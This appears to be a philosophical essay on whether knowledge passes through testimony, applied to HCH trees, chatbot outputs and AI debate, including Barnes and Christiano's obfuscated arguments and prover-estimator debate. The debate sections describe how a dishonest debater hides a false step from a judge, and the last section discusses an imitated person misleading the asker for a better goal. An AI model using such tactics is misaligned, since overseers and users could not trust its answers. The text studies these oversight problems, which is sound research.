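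Carter and Nickel worry in *On Testimony and Transmission* that Jones isn't a practising scientist, so they offer a stronger case. Three leading physicists share a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper. The other two referee it and replicate the result. All three accept that the result meets the standards of their science, but none believes that the particle exists. Stella reads the published paper and teaches the result. If her students now know that the particle exists, they are the first people to know it.

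Tyler Burge, who has defended the transmission view, answers that in such cases the chain as a whole has the knowledge. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. A scientific instrument that reports its readings in words can give its user knowledge, and nobody feels the need to credit the instrument with knowledge.

Defenders can also say that the speaker need only be *in a position* to know. This seems to me the most natural reply in the case of the physicists, who have all the evidence they need and lack only the belief. But it concedes a lot, because if the physicists' evidence is enough for the students to learn from them, the students don't need the physicists to believe the answer.

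### An answer that no copy knew

Suppose again that the root copy returns the product of 351 and 5,019 as a pointer, without reading it. On the strict transmission view, nobody can learn the product from the root copy's testimony. Faulkner's version gives the same result, because no earlier copy knew it either.

Burge's version is easier to satisfy, because the helpers and the root copy might have the knowledge jointly, as they do on Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's cumulative reading. This is harder to defend when copies see only letters and pointers. On Lackey's view, the person who asked can learn the answer in either case if the tree's replies are reliable.

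Stella still differs from the root copy in an important way, because she understands what she says and vouches for it. The root copy is more like Ian, an eight-year-old in another of Carter and Nickel's examples. Ian's father has laryngitis, so Ian phones the internet provider and repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father then fixes the router. A defender of the transmission view can say that Ian relays a message, much as voicemail does, and that the testimony comes from the call centre. But the unread product has no equivalent of the call centre, so anyone who learns from it has to rely on how the tree works rather than on the word of someone who knows.

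### Whose word the answer is

Deborah Tollefsen, Miranda Fricker and Paul Faulkner have argued that a group can itself give testimony. To trust a group's testimony, a hearer needs reason to believe that the group is competent and sincere and stands behind what it says. A commission that publishes a report in its own name and corrects its mistakes can meet these conditions. A plain HCH tree meets them poorly, because most of its copies never learn the tree's final answer.

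Lackey's deflationary view instead treats a group's testimony as the testimony of its spokesperson. The hearer then needs reason to believe that this person's statements are reliable. In the tree, the spokesperson is the root copy. If the root copy has not read the answer, the hearer needs reason to believe not only that he is honest and skilled at arithmetic, but also that he divides questions well and that his helpers' replies are dependable.

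In her later book, Lackey says that a group can assert something that no member asserts, for example through an outside lawyer. According to Ball, Lackey also distinguishes *rogue* spokespersons, whose statements the group may disown, from *bad* ones, whose statements it has to retract. A root copy who sends out a wrong answer is a bad spokesperson, since answering for the tree is his job, so the answer still counts as the tree's.

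We can also treat the answer as the reading of an instrument. The hearer then needs reason to believe, from the instrument's record or design, that it answers questions of this kind correctly and is working properly. A correct reading isn't enough. Graham and Bachman recall Alvin Goldman's example of a box of thermometers that are all stuck at 98°F except one. Someone happens to take her temperature with the working one, which correctly reads 98°F. Goldman thinks she has not learned her temperature, because she could easily have picked a broken one.

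When nobody has read a product, the most suitable way to trust it is as people trust an instrument, since that doesn't require anyone to know the product. But people can check a tree's record only on questions they can answer some other way, and they want HCH for the questions they can't. For those, they have to rely mostly on its design.

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about language models. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both testimony and instruments as models for what people learn from chatbots, and Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also finds problems with the instrument category. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people already treat a chatbot's factual claims as testimony. If it gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, they check the date or adjust their trust, as they would with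 a person. But when it reports a feeling, they dismiss the report without asking how reliable it is.

A language model's outputs may not be testimony, even though people treat them as testimony. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model lacks the intentions needed to give its words literal meaning. They still think people can gain knowledge from those words, which is easier to explain if the model is more like an instrument than a speaker.

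Whether an answer can be trusted also depends on where its words come from. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how two families of models came to deny having minds. The denials were almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. A model might therefore produce a denial because of those dialogues, whatever is going on inside it. Šekrst concludes that such a statement is evidence only if it meets conditions of reference and causation. The tree's product does better on causation because it depends on the helpers' sums.

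*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of people's testimony but not the standing of a testifier, since no speaker takes responsibility for its output. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves sources and defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim). If so, a model trained to imitate HCH might keep the style of the copies' answers but lose the reservations the copies expressed.

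### The footnote that the leaf copy left out

There are good reasons to want someone who knows the answer, because that person provides safeguards that a sentence on a screen does not provide by itself. An engineer who knows that a bridge is safe can explain what she checked. If a crack appears tomorrow, she will stop saying that the bridge is safe. If she was careless, her employer can hold her responsible.

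Suppose a town wants to send 400 runners across an old footbridge at once and asks HCH whether the bridge will hold. The root copy asks one helper how much the runners weigh, and the answer is about 30 tonnes. He asks another helper, a leaf copy, how much the bridge can carry. The leaf copy opens the latest inspection report and finds a limit of 40 tonnes, with a footnote that floodwater kept the inspector from reaching the east pier. He has one line for his reply and writes "40 tonnes". The root copy compares the two numbers and answers yes.

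The leaf copy has an undercutting defeater for the figure of 40 tonnes, but the root copy has never seen it. The root copy has reasoned well from what he received, and the town has no sign that anything is wrong. What the town can do depends on what the tree returns.

The town can ask the root copy for his reasons, but he can only repeat the two numbers. If the town asks the whole question again, another copy will open the report. That copy is the same person with the same single line, so he will probably leave out the footnote too.

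**Answers with doubts.** The leaf copy writes "40 tonnes, but nobody inspected the east pier", and the root copy tells the town to have the pier checked. This works in a small tree. In the tree with ten levels, a leaf copy's doubt passes through ten replies before it reaches the person who asked. Only about 35% of the doubts that matter get through if each copy passes on 90% of them, but if every copy passes on everything, the root copy could receive the doubts of a billion leaf copies.

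If the working behind an answer is searchable, the town can ask a second tree to look for reasons to distrust the figure of 40 tonnes. That tree can see which report the leaf copy opened and find the footnote, even though the leaf copy never mentioned it. If divers later find damage to the pier, the town can also search for every other answer that relied on the same report. The search takes time and could still miss something, but it doesn't depend on the leaf copy noticing that the footnote mattered.

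Someone might reply that these are all design features, which a developer can add whether or not we say that the tree knows the answer. Barnes and Christiano describe one such feature in *Debate update*, for debates in which two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later and show the judge any inconsistency. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot tailor its answers to that part.

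I think this reply is right about questioning and correction. A searchable tree that knows nothing would serve the town better than an expert who knows the answer but refuses to discuss it. Responsibility is harder to design, because the leaf copy may exist for only a day and whoever runs the tree may never have heard of the bridge. But even if the tree knows nothing, the town could still make the operator answer for mistakes, as courts can hold a firm negligent for what it should have known.

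### Errors that neither side can find

Being able to search an answer's working for mistakes helps only if someone can find them. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

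The dishonest debater picks a claim that would support his answer and that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He asserts it without checking it, then defends it with another claim chosen the same way. Before long he is either defending a true claim or has several useful false ones to build on. His opponent can't point to the false ones because nobody has worked out which they are.

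Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can choose some number X and argue as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it is prime.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false, but she can't reliably say which one unless she can factor the number. Each time she picks a claim, her opponent can split it into two claims about smaller ranges, and the false step stays hidden.

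Her own argument that the quick test is correct is also long, so her opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge sees two people with complicated arguments, each saying that the other's is flawed. Every step in the honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If one of the dishonest argument's 10,000 steps is false and the judge checks 100 at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it.

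Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a good judge, who might learn that checking the test is much easier than factoring the number. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest ones looked similar to the dishonest ones. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of an argument to side with the honest debater.

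They concluded that we can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it. They think this limits iterated amplification as well as debate. A model might have learned from experience that a plan will fail, and still give a tree of copies a long argument for the plan that contains a false step the tree can't find. The tree would then fail to dominate the model in Christiano's sense, even though it could inspect every step.

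Making the AI write out its full reasoning in a form people can check does not solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the checkable version may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game between a prover and a critic, called the estimator. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true, without having to find the error.

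1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability from his earlier estimate, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
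4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, a human judges the claim that is left, and the game scores Bob's estimate against that judgment.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that the number has a factor, and we assume there is only one to find, but he doesn't know which range it is in. He can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If a judge could check one claim, and Alice said that 90% was too low, she would gain 10 points nine times out of ten and lose 90 points the other time. She would gain nothing on average, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

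An honest Alice can beat a dishonest Bob. If he gives a true answer a low probability, he must either give a low probability to some true claim that supports it or contradict himself. She follows his largest error from claim to supporting claim until he changes his story or the human catches him. The stakes grow each round, so her win at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

#### What the theorem assumes and proves

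The guarantee for honest provers assumes that Alice can correctly answer every question in her breakdown if asked, and that the breakdown is *stable*. A breakdown is stable for a number ρ if the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and Alice claims that most are. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to bring them down to half of the total, so ρ = 4. By contrast, an argument whose 1,000 steps all have to be true has ρ = 1,000. Bob could reject the whole argument by claiming that exactly one step is false, without knowing which, and the probability he gave each step would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. Alice would gain almost nothing by challenging him.

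With d rounds of division, the theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness.* An honest Alice who meets both assumptions earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness.* For any Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation.

If Alice is right about 60% of questions, she can therefore earn at most 60% of the honest minimum, plus the margin. Soundness does not require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the game rejects it, which makes the game safe but sometimes unhelpful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs instead for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

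They also prove that under slightly stronger conditions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds to it. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The error came from the definition of stability.

The result is an advance on the problem Barnes and Christiano found, but it is some way from a working method. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims in each breakdown, and with ten claims this is over a billion. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at each step, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

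The guarantees are also averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about the one that matters to us. And the game relies on human judgment in the last round. If people make the same mistake about every claim of a certain kind, the debaters will learn to exploit it.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes one hope for debate, that every answer we rely on will rest on something a human fully understood. In a prover-estimator debate, the human may understand only the last small claim. He trusts the rest because of how the game rewards the debaters, which is close to trusting an instrument because of its design. Alice, the honest debater, must still be able to answer each part of the question, though no person has to.

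### When the person would rather say something else

Even a tree with no errors might not answer the question. Joe Collman, who helped develop the rules for Barnes and Christiano's debates, objects that HCH returns whatever the person it imitates would *output*, which need not be an answer. In his deliberately contrived example, someone asks HCH for the capital of France. The imitated person knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it, so HCH replies "42" if the imitation is good.

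A more likely case is that we ask a question of little importance and the copies in the tree think of a much better one. A person who cared about us might answer the better question instead. He might even mislead us if he thought there was too little time to persuade us honestly. Knowing that he would never do this in ordinary life is little reassurance, because he doesn't have the thinking time of a billion copies then. Collman compares relying on his ordinary behavior to predicting what someone would do with a trillion dollars from what he does now.

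One defender of HCH replied that it only has to be a modest research assistant that works on whatever we ask, and that people could use it to build something better. Collman answered that HCH was expected to behave well because it imitates a person, and a modest assistant would have to stop imitating that person whenever he would ignore the question. Developers could reject off-topic replies, but this would not change what the person wanted. If he thought that "42" would save the world, he would try to slip it into a permitted answer.

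Collman's objection applies even when the root copy knows the answer he gives. Lackey describes a case in which Jill sees a killer whale from her boat and tells Phil about it. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have told him the same thing if she had seen nothing. Jill knows there was a whale, but Lackey thinks Phil does not learn it from her. In the same way, the person who questions HCH needs reason to believe that the root copy would not have given the same answer if that answer had been false.
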